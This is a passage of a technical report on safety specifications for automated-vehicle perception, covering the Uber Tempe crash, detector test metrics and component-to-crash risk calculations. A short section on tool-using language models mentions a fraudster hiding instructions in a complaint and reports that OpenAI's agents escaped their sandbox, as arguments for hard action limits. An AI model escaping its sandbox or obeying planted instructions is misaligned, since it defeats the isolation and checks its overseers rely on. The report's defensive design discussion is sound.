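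Krook and colleagues propose replacing much of this review with a mathematical proof. Engineers model sensing, planning, braking and the environment, and a computer checks that no combination of permitted behaviours leads to a collision. Each model then serves as the specification of its component. Engineers can largely check the sensing component on recorded data, without driving the finished car. But Krook and colleagues assume the model of the environment without proving it, and they illustrate the method with a simplified example, so it is not yet known whether the method works for a complex car.

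No learned component meets its specification every time, so they also give each component a permitted probability of breaking it. They assume that a pedestrian appears once every 1,000 hours on 50 km/h urban roads, and they allow one impact below 10 km/h every 100,000 hours. At most one encounter in 100 may end in such an impact, and they divide this 1 per cent among sensing, planning and braking. They allow only one impact above 40 km/h every billion hours, or one in a million encounters. The proof doesn't cover impact speed after a component breaks its specification, so the stricter figure applies unless engineers can show that such failures lead only to slow impacts.

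### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a detailed timeline from the car's data. The system reported no sensor failure and detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away.

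To predict an object's path, the system combined the object's past positions with a goal that depended on its class. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could extrapolate from their movement as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using the object's past positions.

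| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
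| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her classification, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the system recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed it to withhold braking for one second in emergencies, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. After that second, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its design did not allow it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

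The one-second delay probably mattered less than the lost history. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by at most 5 m/s² each second, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the limit. If braking had started 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have slowed by only about 8 mph. Within these limits, the car could have stopped from 44 mph in about 42 metres, a distance it covered at that speed in a little over two seconds. If the system had recognised the woman's path when it first classed her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped in time without emergency braking.

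### What was missing at each interface

The NTSB's timeline of the crash and the changes Uber made afterwards indicate which assumptions and guarantees had not been stated, although the NTSB did not analyse the crash in those terms.

| Interface | What happened | Missing statement | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection to path prediction | A change of class erased the object's history | An object keeps its past positions when its class changes | Permitted the system to forget a moving object |
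| Path prediction to motion planning | The system treated unknown objects as stationary and did not expect people to cross away from a crosswalk | Anything moving towards the car's lane may enter it, whatever its class | Did not require the system to predict a crossing |
| Motion planning to brakes | The system withheld braking for a second and then planned only a gentle slowdown | Brake at once, even if this only makes the impact slower | Permitted the car to hit someone without braking hard |
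| Driving system to operator | The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact | Alert the operator as soon as an emergency begins | Did not require a useful warning |
| Driving system to Volvo's own emergency braking | Uber's system switched Volvo's off | Which braking command takes priority, and which frequencies the radars use | Did not require the two systems to work together |

The last row concerns the automatic emergency braking that came with the Volvo, which could detect pedestrians. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo's simulations suggest that its braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, though they assumed ideal sensors.

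The assumption that people cross only at crosswalks was false, and Uber had enough information to know this. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks, and the operators' training covered such pedestrians.

Uber later made the system keep an object's history when its classification changed, added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, removed the one-second delay and resolved the conflict with Volvo's braking. It ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This supports the diagnosis, but Uber ran the simulation itself, and the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the history because the new version contained other improvements.

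Uber had added the delay to prevent unnecessary hard braking. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. A specification for 45 mph would still need a limit on false reports.

### The operator and the company

NTSB attributes the crash to the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and gives none of these software faults as the probable cause. She looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before impact and up about one second before it. NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

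The NTSB also blames Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traces all three to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were the woman's crossing there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

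Uber's supervision of its operators was a separate problem that better interface specifications would not have corrected. Correcting it might have saved this woman's life, but the software would still not have recognised someone crossing the road. Both sets of causes involve the assumption that an alert person would notice an emergency without any warning from the system. Uber could have checked this assumption with the camera that faced the operator in every car.

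### Language models that act through tools

A detector outputs estimates of vehicle positions, which engineers can compare with the true positions. When a language model uses tools, its output is an action, such as sending an email or paying a refund. Suppose an online shop uses a model to handle complaints. The shop would like it to pay the refund that a fair and experienced employee would pay, but nobody can write that as a rule based on emails and orders, and two experienced employees might disagree.

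Designers therefore restrict what an output can do, whether or not it is correct. The model can only request an action, and an ordinary program carries it out if it satisfies fixed rules:

- Refunds go only to the card that paid for the order.
- No refund exceeds £50 or the price of the order.
- Each order receives at most one refund.
- All other requests for payment go to an employee.

"No refund ever exceeds £50" is a safety property in Lamport's sense, and testers can verify it by examining a short program instead of the model. It holds even if the model misreads a complaint or a fraudster hides instructions in one. It depends on the assumptions that the model has no other route to the payment system, that it cannot change the program, and that the shop's records are correct. OpenAI's agents broke an assumption of this sort when they escaped their sandbox, so the model's isolation needs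 its own specification and tests.

Actions that are each permitted can add up to harm. The model could pay 400 unjustified refunds of £50 and cost the shop £20,000 without breaking a rule. A daily limit of £1,000 on refunds across the whole shop would prevent this. If each of 20 agents had its own £1,000 limit instead, they could still pay out £20,000 in a day.

Combinations of different actions are harder to control. The model may need to look up addresses to answer questions about deliveries, and it has to send emails. With both permissions, it could send a woman's address to a violent former partner who pretends to be asking about a parcel. The designers could add a rule that after opening a customer's record, the model may write only to the address in that record. Like the rule about the catalyst and the cooling water in the chemical plant, this works only if someone has thought of the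 combination. A rule about recipients also doesn't prevent the model from sending an email that wrongly assures a customer that a faulty heater is safe.

Restrictions are also much better at preventing dangerous actions than at ensuring necessary ones. If a customer writes that her heater caught fire, and the model refunds £40 and closes the case, it has obeyed every rule, but nobody warns the other buyers. The shop could forward every complaint containing the word "fire" to an employee, but that would miss a customer who writes only that the heater turned her curtains black. The shop therefore still depends on how well the model judges such cases, which it can estimate only by testing.

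### Assumptions that researchers leave out

Li and colleagues examined how often researchers state the assumptions behind their guarantees for cyber-physical systems (machines, such as cars and drones, that software controls through sensors and motors). They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, and labelled each by subject.

Safety was the most common subject of the guarantees, with 27 per cent of the labels. Among the labels for assumptions, 53.8 per cent concerned the mathematical model of the system and only 8.5 per cent concerned sensing or perception. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare throughout. Many proofs therefore seem to depend on the system having correct information about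 where things are, which Uber's car lacked.

Many of the safety guarantees also hold only from certain starting positions. The guarantee for the invented vehicle detector likewise does not protect a car that first sees an obstacle from 60 metres.

The survey covers published research, not the specifications companies use. Li and colleagues note that their search terms probably under-represent work on perception, that page limits may explain some omissions, and that their broad label for mathematical abstraction may have included assumptions about sensing. The 8.5 per cent is therefore a rough figure, although the gap is wide.

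They recommend that researchers state limits on sensor noise, missing data and delay, as well as minimum detection rates for the classes that matter to safety, and then test how the guarantee changes as these limits loosen. For guarantees that involve chance, they suggest a form with two probabilities:

Pr over data sets [ Pr over trips [ guarantee holds ] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, if engineers collected their data afresh many times, the guarantee would hold on at least 99 per cent of trips for at least 95 per cent of the datasets. A specification that gives only the 99 per cent figure leaves out the chance that the data were unrepresentative.

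### Agreeing on interfaces between teams

Different teams usually build the two sides of an interface, so a detector can report that its conditions have failed only if both teams have provided for the signal. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) describe a process for agreeing on such signals. They developed it in autotech.agil, a German project in which about 40 institutions worked on automated vehicles.

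Safety engineers begin with the hazards. At a pedestrian crossing, they want to know the probability that the detector is missing someone, but the car can't measure this while driving. The experts who built the detector therefore suggest substitutes, such as the model's uncertainty, the weather and the time of day. They also start from known faults, such as glare, an overheating camera or a plastic bag over the lens, and propose signals that would reveal them.

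A coordinator collects the proposals in a shared log, with a description, unit and range of possible values for each, and merges duplicates. The system's architects then work out whether the car can transmit each signal. If it can't, the teams have to find another signal or accept that the car will not detect the problem.

Schubert and colleagues report that before they introduced the process, people were often unsure what information others needed and who was responsible for specifying it. The experts on individual functions often saw supplying it as an extra burden. They say that defined roles and joint workshops helped. This is the developers' own account of one project, with no comparison group and no count of faults found or avoided.

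The process also leaves out the thresholds. The log might record that the detector reports its camera's temperature in degrees, but not the temperature at which the car must slow down. The project did not manage to link every interface formally to the requirement behind it, because its documentation tool had only free-text fields for this. An engineer who later wanted to remove a signal would have to rely on the text in those fields to find out which hazard the signal was meant to control.

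## Choosing test measures that track harm to the system

A specification like the one for the vehicle detector limits several kinds of error separately, but developers usually compare detectors by a single score, most often average precision. A tester counts a reported object as correct if its box overlaps a real object's box enough. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence required to report an object raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, and a perfect detector scores 1.

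Every real object counts equally in this score, whether it is a parked car 150 metres away or a lorry directly ahead. Every image also counts separately, although the car reacts to a series of images.

### A higher score and a worse detector

The hypothetical planner for the motorway car brakes once three of the last five images show a stationary vehicle in the car's lane. Suppose testers compare two detectors for this planner on 1,000 images, each showing one vehicle. In 900 images, the vehicle is too far away to matter. The other 100 are ten consecutive images from each of ten encounters with a vehicle stopped in the car's lane.

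| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Distant vehicles found | 882 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Vehicles in the lane found, image by image | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Average precision | 0.962 | 0.890 |
| Encounters in which the car brakes | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Neither detector reports vehicles that do not exist, so average precision equals the share of vehicles found. Detector A has the better score, but its 20 misses in the lane all come from two encounters in which it never finds the vehicle, and the car hits the vehicle both times. Detector B misses the vehicle in every fifth image of each encounter, so the planner has its three reports by the third image and the car brakes every time.

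Both detectors find 80 of the 100 vehicles in the lane, so leaving the distant vehicles out of the score would not reveal the difference between them. The testers have to count encounters, which standard scores don't do. According to *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024), detection scores don't measure how boxes relate from one image to the next, while tracking scores mainly measure whether each object keeps its identity.

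Unlike Krook and colleagues' specification, standard scores don't account for the direction of an error. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two wrong boxes for a lorry ahead, one too near and one too far away. The one too far away is more dangerous, but standard measures give both the same score because they overlap the lorry equally and their centres are off by the same distance.

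### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed measuring how much a detector's errors change what the car plans to do. A tester runs the planner twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's. Each time, the planner gives a probability for every position the car might move to next. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

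score = Σ *p*(*x*) × log( *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) )

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of position *x* given the true objects, and *q*(*x*) is its probability given the detected ones. Suppose the planner would stop with probability 0.9 if it knew about a car ahead, but only 0.1 if the detector missed it. With natural logarithms, the score for this miss is about 1.76. If missing a distant car changes the probability of stopping only from 0.9 to 0.89, the score is about 0.0005. Missing the distant car therefore adds very little to the score, although nobody has set a weight for distance.

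In scenes where this score and the standard ones disagreed, people sided with the new score 79 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the new score better matches human judgement, but it doesn't show whether detectors with better scores cause fewer crashes.

### Which scores predict collisions

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in closed-loop simulation, in which the car's movements change what its sensors record next. They installed 16 models, one at a time, in the same simulated car: eight types of detector, each after 36 and 72 hours of training. Each model drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. The researchers then calculated each score's correlation with the number of collisions and with the driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for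 collisions and traffic violations. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation.

| Score for the detector | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The nuScenes Detection Score combines a version of average precision with errors in position, size, orientation and speed. The two planner-centric measures predicted collisions worst, probably because they measure how many metres the path changes, regardless of whether it moves towards a pedestrian or away from her. Schreier and colleagues did not test Philion's formula and used only one planner, so planner-centric scoring could still do better with a different formula or planner. With 16 models, a correlation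 of 0.77 has a wide margin of error, roughly from 0.44 to 0.92.

Simply weighting each object by the inverse of its distance worked better, raising average precision's correlation with collisions to 0.955. But it lowered the correlation with the driving score, because it favours cautious cars that complete less of the route. The best measure therefore depends on which outcome an assessor wants to predict.

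Liao and colleagues report similar results from their own earlier simulation study. The correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for average precision and 0.81 for the nuScenes score. When they averaged the nuScenes score with a measure that penalises boxes for leaving part of an object uncovered or placing it too far away, the correlation rose to 0.93. They designed this measure themselves, but both studies suggest that a score is more useful when it accounts for where an error lies relative to the car.

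Other proposals share this aim. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) excludes hidden objects when calculating average precision and compares the corners of boxes instead of their centres, because the corners determine how much room the car has. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates, for each error, how much effort the car would need to avoid a collision.

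### Tests on recorded driving

The same question arises for complete driving systems. In an open-loop test, a system plans a path from recorded data, but the recording continues unchanged whatever the system plans. Such tests are quick and repeatable. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for driving systems that developers had tested both on recordings, with the NAVSIM benchmark, and in closed-loop simulation, with Bench2Drive. Eight systems had complete results. The table gives rank correlations, which measure how closely the systems' order on one test matches their order on the other.

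| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|
| Distance from the recorded driver's path | −0.36 (seven systems) |
| Avoiding collisions that are the car's fault | 0.45 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM's combined score | 0.90 |

Shorter distances from the recorded path are better, so a perfect result in the first row would be −1. With only seven systems, −0.36 could easily be due to chance.

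All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision measure. With so little variation, the measure's surprisingly low correlation does not show that it fails to predict collisions. The closed-loop driving score is also an imperfect measure of harm. In one version, each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.70, and hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.50. Two slow stretches (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49) therefore lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

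SafeDrive had the best results for collisions, drivable area and time to collision but came only fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to these slow-driving penalties. Their explanation is doubtful because they took SafeDrive's driving score from another version of the benchmark, which reports slow driving separately. SafeDrive may still have lost points for running out of time.

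Differences between systems, such as their sensors and training data, may also affect these correlations. *iPad* (2025) avoids much of this problem by comparing two versions of one driving model, each at 20 stages of training. Progress again went with better closed-loop results, but the open-loop collision and time-to-collision scores correlated negatively with them. The suggested reason is that recorded cars do not react. If a system cuts in front of a recorded car, that car continues as before, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve into someone else. A cautious system may score well on a recording but get stuck in traffic.

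### The same miss on different roads

A measure of missed hazards also has to reflect where the misses happen. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car that moves at random among eight states. Each state specifies whether the car is in an intersection or between intersections, whether its speed is above or below 15 metres per second, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. The researchers used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states.

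In the first set of calculations, the perception system initially misses a new hazard with a fixed probability. It always detects the hazard a little later, but that may be too late to avoid an accident. Accidents above 15 metres per second count as serious and the rest as minor. If the system misses one hazard in 1,000, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours, about a year of continuous driving, is 0.1 per cent, and that of a minor one is 0.12 per cent. Missing one hazard in 10,000 reduces both probabilities about tenfold.

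Popov and colleagues then let perception fail in only one kind of situation at a time. The same probability of a miss did more harm between intersections at high speed, but more harm in intersections at low speed. They therefore recommend improving perception first for fast driving between intersections, then fast driving in intersections, then slow driving in intersections, and last slow driving between intersections.

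The frequency of hazards probably explains much of the difference at high speed. In the recordings, cars driving fast between intersections began to brake while still at high speed 2,870 times. Cars driving fast within an intersection did so only twice before leaving it. A team labeling another 100,000 images should therefore not divide them equally among the four situations, and testers should report misses for each situation separately.

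The order of priorities does not apply everywhere. Popov and colleagues consider only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles, so they can treat accidents below 15 metres per second as minor. At a pedestrian crossing, a car travelling at 14 metres per second can kill. An assessor could use the same method there but would need different severity categories.

They also conclude that safety depends even more on the driving policy, which decides how to respond to a hazard. When the policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵, the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours exceeds 3 per cent, even with perfect perception. This comparison with perception has two weaknesses. The policy's figure is a rate over time and perception's is a probability per hazard, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The calculations for perception also assume that no accident happens while a hazard is still overlooked. Even so,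 a team that tests only its detector could miss the larger source of risk.

### Training on the system's objective

If developers know which errors cause harm, they can also train the component to avoid them. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) does this with a detector in a simulated car. In reinforcement learning, a model produces different outputs, and training makes those that earn higher rewards more likely. This method needs only the results of a drive, so it works even when the controller and simulator are ordinary programs whose internal workings are not available to the training algorithm.

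The detector reports objects, the controller sets the car's acceleration, and the simulator moves the car. Four rules then determine how badly the drive went:

- **Collision:** the square of the car's speed when it hits something.
- **Clearance:** how many metres too close the car is to whatever is ahead.
- **Unnecessary braking:** how hard it brakes on a clear road.
- **Progress:** how far its acceleration falls short when the road is clear.

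Fan and colleagues assume that the controller breaks no rule when it has correct information, so they can attribute violations to the detector. They compared detectors trained on detection accuracy alone, on the rules alone and on both, then tested them on a new map. None of the detectors had been trained in fog.

| | Accuracy only | Rules only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision violations, clear weather | 42.8 | 25.1 | 45.7 |
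| Collision violations, fog | 303.6 | 47.4 | 86.1 |
| Accuracy on vehicles ahead in the lane, clear weather | 54% | 84% | 78% |
| Accuracy on other objects, clear weather | 66% | 58% | 68% |

Training on the rules made the detector better at finding objects the rules cover and worse at finding others. The large improvement in fog is promising, but the experiment was small. Training used 100 simulated drives of ten seconds each, or about 17 minutes, and the results have no margins of error. In the thickest fog, the detector trained on the rules was only 28 per cent accurate on vehicles ahead in the lane.

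The rules also exclude everything outside the car's own lane. The detector therefore gets no credit for detecting a pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb until she is in front of the car, when it may be too late to stop.

Liao and colleagues' method needs no simulator. It changes the training formula so that the nearer parts of an object count for more. A point's weight is (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α. With α = 4 and an object whose centre is 10 metres away, a point at 8 metres has a weight of 2.4 and one at 12 metres has a weight of 0.5. Training therefore pulls the detector's boxes towards the car.

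Liao and colleagues added this to SparseDrive, a model that learns detection and planning together, and averaged the results of ten training runs. The collision rate fell by nearly 30 per cent, from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, while the nuScenes score fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. A developer who selected models by nuScenes score would have rejected the one with the lower collision rate. However, these collision rates were calculated on recorded drives, and the results for *iPad* suggest that such rates may not predict what happens when other drivers react.

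### The cost of fitting one planner

*3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, warns that when the measure used to evaluate a detector depends on a planner, errors in the planner can make the evaluation inaccurate. For example, if the planner ignores cyclists, missing them does not lower the detector's score. According to *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), testers should compare scores only if they were computed with the same planner.

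*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for what happens when the planner changes. The system first looks at a whole image in low resolution. It then tests the planner with hypothetical objects to find where an unseen object would change the car's action, and examines those places in high resolution, along with the detected objects that led to the current action. On three sets of recorded drives, this led to the same action as a high-resolution view of the whole image in about 98 per cent of images, using about a quarter of the pixels.

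They then replaced the planner, which assumed a straight path, with one for curved paths. When the system chose where to look by testing the new planner, its action differed from the high-resolution result in 1.5 to 2.9 per cent of images. When it still chose where to look based on the old planner, the action differed in 2.9 to 5.4 per cent. On two of the three sets of drives, using the old planner in this way was worse than viewing the whole image at medium resolution, without using any planner to choose where to look.

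This system can adapt to a new planner by testing it. A detector trained through one controller, like Fan and colleagues', has that controller's priorities in its learned parameters and might need retraining for another. They did not try it with a second controller, so we don't know how much performance it would lose. Liao and colleagues' weighting doesn't depend on a particular planner, which probably makes the resulting detector easier to reuse, but the weighting also can't reflect any one planner's needs.

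### Choosing a measure and checking it

An assessor should start from the hazard and count the events that lead to it. For the motorway car, the main measure could be the share of encounters with a stopped vehicle in which the planner gets its third report too late. This single figure combines distance, timing and runs of misses, and is directly connected to collisions. If engineers already have a formal safety argument for the system, they can derive the errors to count from it.

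A second measure is needed for the opposite error, such as unnecessary braking per hour. Counting failures by encounter also takes far more data than counting them by image. The 1,000 test images covered only ten encounters. Detector A failed in two of them, so its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

Before relying on the measure, the assessor should check it in closed-loop simulation with several versions of the component, and with several planners if the component may be used with more than one. The versions should be about as good as the one that will go into the car, because a measure that separates poor detectors from good ones may not separate two good ones. The assessor should compare the measure with collisions and their severity rather than with a general driving score. For some systems, a formal proof about the closed loop can link the measure to harm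 more firmly than a correlation can.

A system can score well because most of the test is easy. On the nuScenes recordings, Pham Cong and colleagues' low-resolution detector led to the same action as the high-resolution one in 92.7 per cent of images, yet braking was required in only 31 per cent of the cases where it made the car brake. Even their full system, which agreed in about 98 per cent of images overall, agreed in only 68 to 84 per cent of those where the correct high-resolution action changed. Assessors should therefore look separately at the moments when the car has to change its action.

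Another warning sign is a ranking that reverses when conditions change. *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a camera detector and a lidar detector, which uses laser pulses, on simulated pedestrians who suddenly cross the road. In clear conditions the camera detector scored 0.88 and the lidar detector 0.62. In simulated snow the camera detector's score fell to 0.07, while the lidar detector's stayed at 0.62. An average over mostly clear days would favour the camera. *Safety2Drive* also cites an analysis finding that 75 per cent of nuScenes' validation data is straight driving without interaction, so developers cannot assume that a standard test set contains enough difficult cases.

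Assessors should be most suspicious of a measure that developers have also used for training. Fan and colleagues judged their detectors mainly by the same four rules that had supplied the training rewards. An assessor cannot tell from those results whether the car became more dangerous to people the rules don't cover, and would need a separate test with pedestrians on the kerb and vehicles in other lanes.

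## Calculating system risk from component error rates

An assessor needs a crash rate, but even a test that counts the right errors gives only an error rate. Safety cases often omit the step from one to the other. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a published template for autonomous vehicles. The template includes the claims that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of images that contain them. It does not explain how the 87 per cent affects the number of crashes.

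Fränzle and Hein (2024) point out in *Safer Than Perception* that the safety targets for critical manoeuvres are considerably higher than the reliability of perception. A car can still be safer than its detector, because it gets many chances to detect each object and because most errors happen when there is nothing to hit. An assessor therefore can't simply compare the two figures. Salay and colleagues proposed a way to calculate how much these two effects help. Their Integration Safety Case for Perception is a linking argument, which connects test results for a perception component to the safety case for the whole car.

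### Hazardous misperception patterns

Salay and colleagues define a frame as one image or laser scan together with the component's output for it. A misperception is a frame whose output differs from the truth. Most misperceptions are harmless, so the method counts only those that belong to a hazardous misperception pattern. Such a pattern pairs a driving scenario in which a wrong move leads to a crash with all the sequences of misperceptions that would cause that move.

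For example, suppose a car is waiting to turn left while another car approaches. The detector could make the waiting car turn too early by missing the approaching car in many frames, or by repeatedly placing it too far away. If a single missed frame would not make the car turn, it is not in the pattern of errors that causes the early turn.

Each pattern contributes three factors to the risk:

- **Exposure:** how often the car is in the scenario.
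- **Error-sequence rate:** how often the component produces one of the dangerous sequences during the scenario.
- **Crash rate:** how often such a sequence ends in a crash.

The bound on the total risk is then:

P(crash caused by misperception) ≤ Σ (exposure × error-sequence rate × crash rate) + residual

The sum runs over all patterns, which the analysts define so that they do not overlap. The residual allows for crashes that fit no pattern.

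Dangerous sequences are rare, so their rate would be hard to measure directly. Salay and colleagues therefore divide each scenario by conditions that affect the detector but not how the car has to drive, such as the light or the colour of other vehicles. For each condition, they calculate the sequence rate from the error rate in single frames and weight it by how common the condition is. Weather offices and vehicle sales statistics could supply some of these weights.

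Developers can use the formula from the top down, dividing the crash risk they are willing to accept among the patterns as a risk budget until each test has a limit to meet. They can also use it from the bottom up, inserting measured error rates to get an upper estimate of the crash risk and to see which pattern and which condition contribute most.

### The stopped car

Salay and colleagues analysed one pattern, in which the car approaches a stationary car in its lane. Their detector, PointPillars, finds objects in laser scans at ten frames a second. Its output goes to a tracker, a program that keeps a record of each object and drops it only after nine misses in a row. The car travels at up to 40 km/h and brakes at 2.01 m/s² normally and 2.86 m/s² at most.

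At full speed, the car has to start braking about 35 metres away to stop four metres behind the stopped car. Braking takes about 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. Salay and colleagues found through physics and simulation that a crash becomes unavoidable if the car wrongly interrupts its braking for at least 0.48 seconds, or five frames. This shortest interruption begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car, and the moving car accelerates during it. The tracker compensates for the detector's first nine misses, so the detector has to miss the stopped car at least 9 + 5 = 14 times for a crash to become unavoidable.

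If *p* is the probability of a miss in one frame, and misses are independent of one another, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is:

Σ (from *k* = 14 to 55) C(55, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(55 − *k*)

Here C(55, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 55 frames are misses. To estimate *p*, Salay and colleagues tested the detector on frames with a car ahead, taken from KITTI, a set of recordings from Karlsruhe, Germany. They counted a scene as crowded if it had more than ten objects within 40 metres. For each figure, they used the upper end of a 99 per cent confidence interval.

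| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution (product of the last two rows) | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. For exposure, Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The car moves 1.11 metres between frames, so about 0.0022 of all moments mark the end of an approach. They set the crash rate to 1, as if every dangerous sequence ended in a crash. The bound is therefore:

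0.0022 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 1 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷

This is a probability per state, meaning per snapshot of the car and its surroundings, and there are ten snapshots a second.

### One crash in 125 hours

The conversion of the bound into hours and the recalculations for other systems are this report's, made with Salay and colleagues' formula. An hour contains 36,000 states, so the bound allows about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in roughly 125 hours. At that rate, someone who drove two hours a day would crash about every two months. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, take one severe accident in 100,000 hours as the standard that human drivers set. The bound is about 800 times that rate, although it counts all collisions, including mild ones.

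Several cautious assumptions inflate the figure. Few drivers find a stopped car at every intersection, and even fewer approach every intersection at the speed limit. Using upper bounds for the miss rates also has a large effect, because the result depends on 14 misses and therefore rises very steeply with *p*. Using the measured miss rates and shares instead of their upper bounds would make the result about 170 times lower.

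Setting the crash rate to 1 inflates the figure even more. The formula then counts every approach with 14 or more misses as a crash, even if the misses are scattered, but the tracker drops the car only after nine misses in a row. If misses are independent, a run of nine occurs in about one approach in 185 million, even at the upper bounds. Nearly all the sequences counted as crashes would therefore not interrupt the braking. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that some sequences of 14 or more misses are harmless, and suggest that simulation could give a more accurate crash rate.

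The formula can also be used to calculate the highest acceptable miss rate from a risk target. Suppose the risk budget allows one collision with a stopped car in a million hours. The car makes 80 approaches an hour, so at most one approach in 80 million may contain a dangerous sequence. According to the formula, a detector could miss about 3.8 per cent of frames and still meet this target. This limit seems very lenient, and it depends on the tracker and on the misses being independent.

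### The same detector with a different tracker

Suppose engineers install the detector in a car whose tracker drops an object after three misses instead of nine. They might want this because a tracker that takes longer to drop objects also keeps objects that were never there, which causes unnecessary braking. Now only 3 + 5 = 8 misses are enough to cause a crash.

The probability of at least eight misses in 55 frames is 2.9 per cent in ordinary scenes and 25 per cent in crowded ones. With the same weighting as before, a dangerous sequence occurs in 4 per cent of approaches. The bound rises by a factor of about 400, to 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ per state, or about three crashes an hour, although the detector's miss rate and average precision have not changed.

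Shortening the tracker's memory would also change the developers' priorities. With the original tracker, crowded scenes account for 89 per cent of the bound, so a team would try to improve the detector there first. With the shorter memory, ordinary scenes account for 72 per cent, so the team would start with those. A team that knew only the detector's error rates could not tell which kind of scene contributed more to the bound.

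### Misses that come in runs

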